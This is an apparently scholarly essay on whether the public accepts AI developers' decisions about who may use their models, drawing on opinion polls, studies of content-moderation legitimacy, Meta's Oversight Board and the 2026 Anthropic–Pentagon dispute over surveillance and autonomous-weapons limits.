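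Safety testing is the task that people most clearly want done by someone outside government and industry. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American competitiveness in technology. Seventy-two per cent of adults thought independent experts should test the safety of AI systems before release, while 48% thought the government should and 37% thought each company should. When asked who should write the rules, 54% named the government, 53% wanted companies to write shared rules together, and 16% would let each company write its own.

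Those figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could name several bodies and did not have to rank them. Even so, the 37-point gap between companies setting rules jointly and companies setting them individually suggests that many people object less to industry making rules than to a firm making rules for itself. A developer makes rules for itself when it writes the criteria for its own access programme.

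The contrast between ratings and choices is sharpest in Fathom's *AI Governance*, which reports a national poll from the spring of 2026 that used both. In the poll, 71% of respondents said they trusted independent experts on AI, 61% technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. Although more respondents trusted companies than federal agencies or elected officials, when asked to choose, they preferred shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%.

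People can also want decisions to be shared without caring much about it. In Fathom's survey, 90% of respondents rated child safety "very important" to a good future with AI, while 43% said the same of community input in AI decisions.

### How the options shape the answer

Changing one option in a choice question can change support for the other, because some people choose an option only because they dislike the alternative. In an AI Policy Institute question, 57% chose to ban new data centres from their community when the alternative was a local data centre with no rules specific to AI. Support for the same ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency requirements.

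The company option in the same poll was similarly unattractive. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which prints every question in full, describes company-led standards as companies writing their own standards and judging whether they meet them. Under the government option, the government would "set clear safety standards" and evaluate companies against them. Voters could not choose standards written by companies but checked by outsiders. They also could not choose independent experts to write and check the standards, although Gallup's results suggest that this would have been a popular answer. Many of the 62% who chose the government may have done so because it was the only outsider available.

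What respondents read beforehand also matters. The AI Policy Institute says that it mostly paired each option with its strongest objection, and the question on standards does give a reason for each side. But that question came sixth in a series about safety review, and two of the earlier questions mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The question on required and voluntary review contained no arguments, though the one just before it gave the case for and against formal review. Voters who had just thought about bioweapons were probably more favourable to government than they would have been after questions about bureaucracy. This context is at least relevant to access decisions, since such weapons are among the reasons to restrict access.

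Careful wording usually shrinks a majority without reversing it. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about a pause in AI research, using more neutral language than earlier polls and including the views of technology leaders who opposed one. It estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. The pollster YouGov had found 60% in favour and 21% against with a question that also included a short statement of opposition, so polls can differ even when both present an opposing view. Support ranged from 59% to 78% across the AI Policy Institute's eight questions on federal oversight. Support for international coordination on advanced AI is more sensitive to wording. Fathom found that it dropped when the question stated that the United States would give up some control. RAND's question about a "multinational partnership" did not mention this, and support for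 that option might also fall if it did.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that makes a single loaded phrase less likely to determine the answer. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each person made nine choices. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, they could estimate how much each one contributed to the choice.

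Safety mattered most, with a gap of 12 percentage points over innovation. Whether a proposal came from government or a technology firm mattered much less, with a gap of only about three points in government's favor. That gap slightly understates the preference for government, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals came from the same type of body, so their source could not affect the choice. When the sources differed, the government's proposal won about 53% of the time. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of voters who expressed a preference chose the government.

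Part of the difference comes from geography. Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and those in Brazil slightly preferred firms. The survey format probably explains more. Respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment could choose a proposal from technology firms because it put safety first, and nothing in the description implied that firms would assess their own work. This suggests that much of the opposition to company-led rules in other polls is opposition to weak rules, and that a company would face less of it if it could show its rules were strict. The subject also matters, since people had no clear preference between government and firms on AI in the workplace but favoured government for policing and warfare, which are closer to the capabilities that access decisions concern.

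American respondents also showed no clear preference between national and international regulation. This is a reason to doubt that Americans have a settled wish for international control, even though a multinational partnership did well in RAND's survey. The appealing word "partnership" may have helped, since it appeared in the two most popular substantive answers.

The sponsors of these polls often had their own views on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments, and it describes its poll results as a "clear mandate" for policymakers. The AI Policy Institute wrote its own questionnaire and called its report *The AI Safety Majority*. Fathom takes no money from corporations, but it argues for giving third-party experts a seat in AI oversight and says that this is "where the legitimacy lies". A poll can show only whether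 people see that arrangement as legitimate, and no respondent had to consider who would appoint the experts or who could remove them.

Several of the surveys' sponsors favour more oversight. That does not make their results false, but agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among sponsors with opposing views on oversight. Lundgren and Tallberg, two academics who described government and firms in the same neutral terms, found the smallest preference for government.

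A forced choice can also make an option look unacceptable when people only like it less than the alternative. Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents to choose between proposals and also to rate each one from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Proposals developed by technology firms scored lower than those developed by governments, but still averaged above the midpoint. Apparently, many people who would prefer that the government write the rules would still support rules written by companies.

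## Experiments on when people accept a private company's decisions

Psychologists and political scientists have long studied why people accept decisions they would not have made themselves. The classic research concerns police and courts. The most relevant research on private companies concerns social media firms, which have judged their users' posts for years. In both settings, people care who decides and how, but they also care a great deal about whether they agree with the result.

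### Fair treatment by police and courts

For *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tyler (1990) interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone in 1984. He asked what they thought of the city's police and courts, how far they complied with the law, and what dealings they had had with either institution in the previous 12 months. A year later he interviewed a random 804 of them again. The second interview helps because people who already respect the police may be quicker to describe an encounter as fair. It let Tyler check whether changes in a person's attitudes went along with changes in their behaviour.

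People who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to comply with the law. Their view of the authorities depended more on how fairly officials had treated them than on whether they got the result they wanted. A driver fined by an officer who listened and explained could come away with more respect for the police than one let off by a rude officer. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler writes that people obey both because the process seems fair and unbiased and because it fits the values they already hold.

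By analogy, a security researcher would probably be more willing to accept an AI developer's refusal if the developer had published its criteria in advance, let the researcher explain the work, and given a reason for it. All three are easier for the developer than changing the decision.

But Tyler's study was a survey, and it measured fairness by asking people how fairly they had been treated. Someone who wins a case may remember the judge as fairer because they won. Properly separating the effect of the outcome from the effect of fair treatment requires an experiment in which a researcher randomly assigns the outcome and the decision-maker.

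### Who should take down a Facebook post

For *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) recruited American Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 93 who passed their attention checks. Each participant saw four real posts, drawn from a set of nine that might break Facebook's rules on hate speech, misinformation or inciting violence. Pan and colleagues attributed the decision on one post to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of Facebook users. Each decision to keep a post up or take it down was random, and participants learned only at the end that the decisions were invented.

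After each decision, participants rated their agreement with five statements: that they were satisfied with how the decision-maker had handled the case, that it could be trusted, that it could be fair and impartial, that Facebook should keep using it, and that it should be the authority on such decisions. The five ratings added up to a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury. It also scored 1.0 point higher than the contractor, but that gap could be due to chance. Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to do best, because it is both independent of the company and democratic.

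Agreement with the decision made a much larger difference than the process used to reach it. Pan and colleagues measured agreement on a five-point scale, and each step up added about 1.9 points to the legitimacy score. Someone who fully agreed with a decision therefore rated the decision-maker about 7.4 points higher than someone who fully disagreed, four times the largest gap between any two processes. Replacing an algorithm with an expert panel raised the score about as much as a one-step increase in agreement.

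The experiment's design favoured finding a strong effect of outcomes, which weakens the result as evidence that a better process won't win over the people a company refuses. Pan and colleagues deliberately chose posts that split opinion, so participants had strong views about what should happen to the posts, and they described each process only briefly. No version added a hearing, reasons or an appeal, so the experiment compared decision-makers but did not test most of what Tyler means by fair procedure. The statement about satisfaction also comes close to measuring whether participants agreed with the decision, although Pan and colleagues got consistent results when they analysed the five statements separately.

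In explaining their answers, 42% of participants said in some form that groups are more trustworthy or impartial than individuals, and a quarter praised the experts' training. Independence from Facebook came up much less often. Eight per cent of those who called the expert panel the most impartial process cited it, as did 6% of those who chose the jury. Thirty per cent worried that jurors would impose their own opinions.

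Among participants, 51% thought the algorithm was the most impartial of the four, but 34% thought it was the least trustworthy, often because they thought it lacked human judgement or performed badly. An AI developer that screened applicants automatically might get the same reaction, especially from researchers whose legitimate work looks suspicious on paper.

Some institutions survive decisions that people hate. Pan and colleagues cite the US Supreme Court, whose standing did not measurably fall after it settled the disputed presidential election of 2000. Political scientists call the goodwill that helps an institution through such decisions "diffuse support", and courts have had generations to build it. Most Americans had no opinion of Anthropic in the spring of 2026, so the company had little diffuse support when it began choosing users for Claude Mythos.

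### Decision-makers people disagree with

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) included the company's own leadership, which was not among the four processes in the previous experiment. They surveyed 3,000 Americans through YouGov in the summer of 2023 about who should decide whether online content is harmfully misleading. They addressed the influence of outcomes directly by telling participants to suppose that they disagreed with a decision the moderators had made.

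Martel and colleagues asked each participant to rate 20 possible decision-makers from 1 to 7 on five statements adapted from Pan and colleagues. The decision-makers differed in who their members were, how many there were, whether they had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and whether they discussed the content with each other. The table gives the average ratings.

| Decision-maker | Legitimacy when people disagree with the decision (1–7) |
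|---|---|
| Nationally representative jury: 30 members, tested, with discussion | 4.2 |
| Politically balanced jury: 30 members, tested, with discussion | 4.2 |
| Three experts in the subject, no discussion | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers, no discussion | 4.1 |
| Three journalists, no discussion | 3.7 |
| Politically balanced jury: three members, untested, no discussion | 3.6 |
| Nationally representative jury: three members, untested, no discussion | 3.4 |
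| Jury of the platform's users: three members, untested, no discussion | 3.2 |
| Computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the social media company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |

In the experiment by Martel and colleagues, people thought the head of the company had no more right to decide than a coin flip. Some of this may be a reaction to Mark Zuckerberg, whom the description named as an example, and some may reflect the preference for groups over individuals that Pan and colleagues found. People might be more accepting of a team of specialists inside the company, which is a more realistic picture of how a developer would vet applicants. The experiment did not include such a team, so its result applies mainly to access decisions that the public associates with a chief executive.

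People in the experiment saw a jury of ordinary people as more legitimate when it had 30 members rather than three, when its members' knowledge was tested, and when they could talk to each other. Enlarging the jury to 3,000 added nothing further. A jury with all three features seemed as legitimate as the experts. An organiser can control these features, and the results support the idea of a citizens' panel, a group that is chosen by lottery to mirror the population and hears evidence before making recommendations. Such a panel may appeal across party lines. Republicans rated the best juries higher than the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts.

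In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment on AI regulation, by contrast, it made little difference whether a proposal came from government or technology firms. But their participants knew what each proposal was for, while Martel and colleagues' participants knew only that they disliked the decision. Together, the experiments suggest that who decides matters most to people when they cannot judge the decision itself or when they dislike it.

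### Meta's Oversight Board

If people do not accept Mark Zuckerberg's decisions, his company can ask someone else to make them. Facebook, now called Meta, wrote in *Public Consultation* (2019) that it had come to believe it "should not make so many of those decisions on its own". It proposed an independent body to hear appeals in its hardest cases. The first members of this body, the Oversight Board, took office in 2020 and included former judges and a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize.

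Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, argues that Meta created the Board mainly to make its decisions look legitimate at a time of scandal, and only in small part to improve them. To gain that legitimacy, Meta had to give up some power. It put $130 million into an independent trust to fund the Board, added $150 million in 2022, and promised to carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts. But it kept most of its operations out of the Board's reach, including advertising and the systems that determine how widely a post spreads. The Board can only make recommendations on broader policy, though Meta must reply to them in public. Douek compares this to authoritarian governments that tolerate fairly independent courts but don't let them rule on the matters those governments care about most.

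According to Next TV's *Survey*, a Gallup and Knight Foundation poll of about 3,000 Americans in late 2019 and early 2020 found that 80% did not trust large technology companies to make the right decisions about content. Respondents trusted the government even less, and 81% favoured independent oversight boards. The AI surveys show much the same pattern.

People can favour an oversight board without trusting the company that sets it up. In a report on what Americans want from content oversight boards, Gallup and Knight Foundation (2020) concluded that adopting a board would not automatically raise trust in a company, and that the effect would depend on the board's features. Americans cared most about transparency and diverse membership, followed closely by who appoints the members. They cared less about whether the board could force the company to act. People may therefore accept a board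 that has little power, which would benefit the company, so public acceptance does not prove that an arrangement is sound.

The Board itself has earned respect. Early critics called it a sham, Douek writes, but within a few years newspapers were reporting its rulings much as they report a court's, legal databases included them, and civil liberties groups, politicians and a police force were sending it submissions. She credits it with real independence and with reforms that campaigners had sought for years. Nearly all of this evidence concerns lawyers, journalists, officials and activists, though the wider public has sometimes taken part. The Board received 9,666 comments on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, but Douek calls that volume an outlier, and all the Board's cases in the second half of 2023 drew only 245.

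None of this shows that Meta gained legitimacy from the Board's reputation. Douek also doubts that the reputation is a useful measure of success. She thinks the Board has often avoided the hardest questions, which it was created to answer. In the Trump case, for example, it upheld the suspension but left the company to decide how long it should last. Observers gave the Board credit anyway, because it looked better than unexplained decisions by Zuckerberg. Martel and colleagues' results show that this is a low standard.

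Members of the Board now want AI developers to learn from it. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes the Board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), Nossel, a Board member, draws on her experience there to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*, in October 2026. The Board has unusual experience of supervising a technology company from outside, and it also has an interest in seeing its model of oversight spread.

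A direct copy of Meta's Oversight Board would cover only part of an access decision. The Board reviews whether Meta followed its own policies and values in a particular case. Its counterpart at an AI company could therefore tell a rejected researcher whether the company had applied its criteria properly, but the company would still decide whether to restrict the model at all and which kinds of user qualify. The company could also end the arrangement, just as Meta announced it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States, whom Americans rate almost as highly as any other moderators.

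### Voluntary restraint and the demand for regulation

Companies can also try to win acceptance by limiting what they do before a government makes them. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether this reduces demand for government regulation. Their experiments measured how three groups that press for environmental regulation (voters, activists and government officials) responded when firms adopted voluntary environmental programmes. The bird conservation organisation Audubon helped them reach the activists.

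Relatively modest company programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The response of activists and officials is striking, since one might expect people who work on an issue to notice when a company offers less than a law would require.

An access programme is this kind of voluntary restraint. A developer gives up some sales by withholding a capability from most customers, and can point to the programme as a sign that it is handling the danger. If people respond as they did to environmental programmes, even a weak access programme could reduce pressure for a public licensing system. One developer's programme should have less effect than a joint scheme, because people can see that its competitors have promised nothing. The self-policing agreement that President Trump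 announced for the AI industry in September 2026 is closer to the conditions in which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect.

Voluntary action can also increase support for regulation. In two other studies of companies that adopt politically contested practices, such as cage-free eggs or sustainable forestry, announcing a change could increase public support for a law requiring the same practice, though the effect depended on people's politics. The two sets of findings are compatible if a voluntary programme makes its own terms seem normal. People might then support a law that requires every developer to vet users, but lose interest in a stricter one that gives the vetting to a public body.

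A factory that cuts its emissions normally bears a cost for everyone else's benefit, but a developer that restricts access to a model may also gain from it, through closer relations with large customers or a reputation for having something too powerful to sell. People who notice this might give the company less credit for the restriction.

The effect also complicates the moral case for leaving access decisions with companies. On Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a company has a better claim to decide while no public body could do the job significantly better. If its voluntary programme weakens demand for such a body, the company helps to prolong the absence that justifies its authority. Public acceptance would then result from the company's strategy and be poor evidence of its right to decide.

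### From deleted posts to dangerous capabilities

Facebook users can often read the post that a moderator is judging, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can see what a restricted model can do, who applied to use it, or why the company refused. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. An extortionist could learn from a detailed refusal how to word the next application, and attackers could learn from a full account of a model's abilities where to look for weaknesses. But a company can't give people notice, reasons or appeals without disclosing some information. Americans valued transparency and diversity most in an oversight board, and transparency is probably the feature that an AI developer would find hardest to provide.

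Secrecy may also make the process matter more relative to the outcome. Pan and colleagues' participants could form their own view of each post, and that view influenced them far more than the process did. People who cannot see a decision must judge it mostly by who made it and how. Martel and colleagues' participants were in a similar position because they saw no particular decision. Their ratings of experts and of a company's head differed by 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. The choice of decision-maker could therefore matter more for a hacking tool than for a Facebook post.

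That would last until something went wrong. If an approved user attacked a hospital, the public would learn the details of that attack but wouldn't know about the attacks that earlier refusals had prevented. Judging by Pan and colleagues' evidence, a record of careful procedure would then do little to protect the company's standing.

A developer can reduce secrecy without publishing individual files. It can publish its criteria, the number of applications it refuses and the number of refusals it reverses, and let outside reviewers with security clearance read the rest. People would still have to accept a reviewer's assurance in place of the reasons, which takes more trust than a driver needs to accept a decision by Tyler's fair-minded police officer.

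Most of the people at risk from a bad access decision also have no part in making it. Tyler asked people about their own dealings with officials, but an AI company deals with the applicant, and the person harmed by a bad decision may be a patient at a hospital the applicant later attacks, who had no notice and no hearing. Applicants might like a lax procedure, and some of what would please them, such as detailed reasons and repeated chances to appeal, could increase the danger to everyone else. Pan and colleagues and Martel and colleagues studied bystanders, so their results are more relevant here than Tyler's, but those bystanders had little to fear from a misleading post.

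The link Tyler draws between legitimacy and obedience is less useful here for the same reason. Roads become safer if most drivers respect the speed limit, but an access rule can fail because one determined criminal gets round it, and refusing that person politely will not stop them from trying. Legitimacy should help more with honest users, who may describe their work truthfully, guard their login details and report abuse if they think the system is fair.

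Many applicants are organisations, which do not feel respected in the way a driver does. A bank's security staff may appreciate a polite explanation, but its directors will want to know whether a competitor got access on easier terms. They probably care more about consistency between applicants than about a sympathetic hearing.

A state that a company denies access can do far more than an unhappy Facebook user, such as cancel contracts, pass a law or order the company to change its decision. A fair procedure also might not win over the state's citizens. Judging by the partisan shifts in trust since 2024, many would take sides based on their own opinions of the refusal and of the government of the day.

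## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a company refuses a government customer

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. The government responded by barring the company from defence work. The refusal was an access decision because it set conditions on how one customer could use the model. Pollsters asked Americans about it within days.

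### From a contract to a blacklist

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contests. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser rules than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the rules had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

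Anthropic could not enforce those rules itself. Once it had delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it could not see what users typed, alter the model or switch it off. Its power over access came from a contract, so it relied on the Pentagon to honour the terms.

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

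On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because he would be treating Claude as both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without. Amodei refused the day before the deadline, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*.

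On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company that did business with the military could do any with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems. The law Hegseth cited is meant for cases where an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. But on the morning of 4 March, the official whose memo had called Anthropic a "hostile party" emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

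### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law allowed. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

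The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the challenge under the other law, declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reviewed the designation in June and kept it, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

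On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

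On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, despite the ruling in California.

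Both courts were deciding what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms, so their rulings don't settle whether a company should set limits on the military.

### What the polls asked

Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before the deadline, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% thought technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government wants to use them differently. When asked a second question that included the trade-off, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses of their technology, including by banning domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access.

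The 53% figure is the better guide to whether people accept a company's authority, because someone can believe that a company has a responsibility to set limits and still want the government to be able to overrule it. ITIF paraphrases both questions, so their exact wording is unknown.

The other polls date from March, after the designation and during the war with Iran. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,541 registered voters between 8 and 12 March. It asked what should happen if an AI company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes:

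- 42% said the company should have the right to decide, regardless of what the military wants.
- 23% said the company and the military should work out a compromise.
- 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology, whether or not the company agrees.

This question comes close to measuring perceived legitimacy because it asks about a right rather than trust. The 42% is lower than ITIF's 53%, but the compromise option probably attracted some people who would have backed the company if forced to choose a side. When Change Research then described the actual dispute, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Hegseth and the Pentagon, and 21% were unsure.

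Compromise was even more popular in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a Morning Consult survey of 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March. Asked about a company that rules out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, 41% wanted the government to negotiate limits or safeguards, and only 12% wanted it to require the company to allow those uses. Another 16% wanted the government to ban the company from doing business in the United States, and 31% were unsure. The options didn't include accepting the refusal and buying from another company, so the poll doesn't measure how many people would have preferred that.

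Data for Progress (2026) surveyed 1,251 likely voters online from 6 to 8 March and asked whether the government should be able to "compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access" to their technology. For military operations, 39% agreed and 53% disagreed. For analysing citizens' personal data, 29% agreed and 66% disagreed. Words like "compel" and "unrestricted" tend to encourage opposition, although each question also began with the government's reason for wanting access.

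These averages hide large differences between the parties. The table shows the share taking the company's side on each question, ordered from most to least Republican support. ITIF did not publish figures for independents.

| Position | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have a responsibility to set limits (ITIF) | 67% | 73% | – | 65% |
| Government should not be able to compel access for analysing citizens' data (Data for Progress) | 66% | 74% | 76% | 52% |
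| Companies should be allowed to restrict uses (ITIF) | 53% | 58% | – | 43% |
| Government should not be able to compel access for military operations (Data for Progress) | 53% | 67% | 62% | 36% |
| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth (Change Research) | 47% | 78% | 60% | 14% |

Most Republicans accepted the general principle that companies should limit how their products are used, but in Change Research's poll they sided with Hegseth, the Republican defence secretary, over Anthropic by 62% to 14%. This contradicts Change Research's claim that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines". Democrats were most supportive when the question named the two sides. The polls sampled different groups, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the drop in Republican support is far too large to dismiss.

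Several Trump voters told Change Research that a company which takes government money should let the government use its product freely. One compared Anthropic to a fork manufacturer telling customers not to eat with their right hand. The complaint is less persuasive because Anthropic's limits were already in place when the Pentagon awarded the $200 million agreement, and the Pentagon later asked to change the terms.

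### Why people back companies they do not trust

In the ITIF survey, only 14% of adults named AI companies as the institution they trusted most on AI decisions, but 53% would let those companies restrict how the military uses their technology. Even if the 53% includes everyone in the 14%, at least 39% of adults, or nearly three-quarters of those who would allow the restrictions, did so without naming AI companies as most trusted.

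Part of the explanation is that the 14% comes from a question that made respondents choose one institution, so it leaves out people who trust AI companies a good deal but trust another institution more. The 15% in the Anthropic Public Record measures something different, because respondents could say they trusted several institutions. In the ITIF survey, the military also got 14%, behind an independent scientific or ethics review board at 22%, and 25% were unsure whom to trust. The next question offered only a company and the military, so people who would have preferred a review board had to choose between those two.

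Distrust of the government could then lead many of them to side with the company. In the survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 61% had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them or violating Americans' rights, and 26% had at least a fair amount. The party splits fit this explanation well, because the people with the most confidence in the current government are the least inclined to let a company refuse it. ITIF found that 54% of Republicans supported using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, compared with 28% of Democrats.

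If support for Anthropic comes mainly from distrust of this particular government, some of it is support for whoever opposes Trump. Pew found that Republicans and Democrats swapped places on trusting the government to regulate AI after Trump returned to office. They might also swap places on a company's right to refuse if a conservative company turned down a Democratic administration, but none of these polls can test that.

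Many people also agreed with Anthropic's limits. ITIF found that 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. Only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. AI-powered mass surveillance was considered too dangerous by 54% of adults and necessary for safety by 30%. The question behind the 53% figure mentioned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so people may have supported the company's right to refuse because they disliked those uses.

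Data for Progress provides the best evidence for this explanation. It asked the same people about the same demand in two settings, military operations and citizens' data. Republicans supported compulsion for military operations by 55% to 36% but opposed it for citizens' data by 52% to 40%. Party loyalty cannot explain the reversal, because the same administration would have done the compelling in both cases. The questions also had different introductions, and the military one mentioned China and Russia, so the change in use may not account for the whole shift. But the pattern matches Pan and colleagues' finding, in a study of Facebook posts, that people's view of a decision-maker depended heavily on whether they agreed with the decision.

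Public support for the limits depends on how pollsters describe them. Quinnipiac University's March poll found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it, but respondents split 45% to 44% on the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes". Anthropic would never have described its limit that way, and the phrase covers foreign surveillance that the company already allowed. Still, the Pentagon might have won more public support by talking about security than by demanding unrestricted access.

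Agreement with Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation either. Change Research's question about companies' rights referred only to unspecified "certain purposes", and respondents still favoured the company over the military by 42% to 17%. The most revealing test would be to poll people about a company that refuses a use most of them approve of, such as defending American hospitals from foreign hackers. If support for the right to refuse collapsed, that would suggest people had been endorsing Anthropic's judgement rather than its authority to decide.

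Refusing to take part in something is also different from deciding what others may do. Someone may not want doctors to run the prison system and still think a doctor should be able to refuse to assist at an execution. They may also not want AI companies making decisions about AI in general, yet think it legitimate for a company they don't trust to decline to supply a surveillance programme. This would resolve much of the puzzle, because ITIF's two questions would then be about different kinds of power.

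The same distinction makes the polls weak evidence about access programmes. When Anthropic refused two uses, the Pentagon could turn to other vendors, and Hegseth told Amodei that it had many. But hospitals denied a tool that only one developer can offer may have no alternative. No pollster compared the two situations, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Finally, most people knew little about the dispute. In the ITIF survey, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it and only 12% had heard "a lot". Separately, 30% were unsure what they thought of supply-chain-risk designations. People who have never thought about an issue often base their answer on the question itself, which may be why the compromise option did so well when pollsters offered it.

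Low awareness makes the results less stable but does not explain why respondents favoured the company. Of those aware of the dispute, 50% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35% called it necessary for national security. ITIF also gives figures of 47% and 29%, presumably for the whole sample. If so, respondents who knew about the dispute favoured Anthropic by a slightly smaller margin than the whole sample did.

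Two of the polls had sponsors with a stake in the dispute. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) presents the Data for Progress results alongside a call for Congress to stop an "unholy alliance" of AI and data brokers. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation. But that organisation's poll also found the most support of any of the polls for negotiation between the two sides, which was not a strong endorsement of Anthropic.

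Agreement with the limits and distrust of the government have the most evidence behind them, and they probably reinforce each other. Both depend on circumstances, so a company that took these polls as general permission to decide who may use its models could lose public support as soon as it refused something popular or faced a government that more people trusted.

### Private refusal as a check on the state

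Whether people accepted Anthropic's refusal is a separate question from whether the company should have been able to refuse. The case for allowing refusal is that governments have had to rely on clerks, soldiers and telephone engineers to watch a whole population or fight a war, and some of those people could refuse. AI that reads everyone's records or picks its own targets can do the work of many of them. The company that supplies it may then be one of the few parties outside government still able to object.

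A supplier may also know things its customer does not. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits came from its understanding of how its models fail, not from second-guessing the military's expertise. That knowledge is a reasonable basis for saying Claude is not ready to control a weapon. It does less to justify the limit on surveillance, because part of Anthropic's worry there was that the technology would work too well.

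The most direct reply is that officials who answer to voters should make military policy. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI makes a good point about dependence, because the military cannot replace an AI model quickly, as the six-month phase-out shows.

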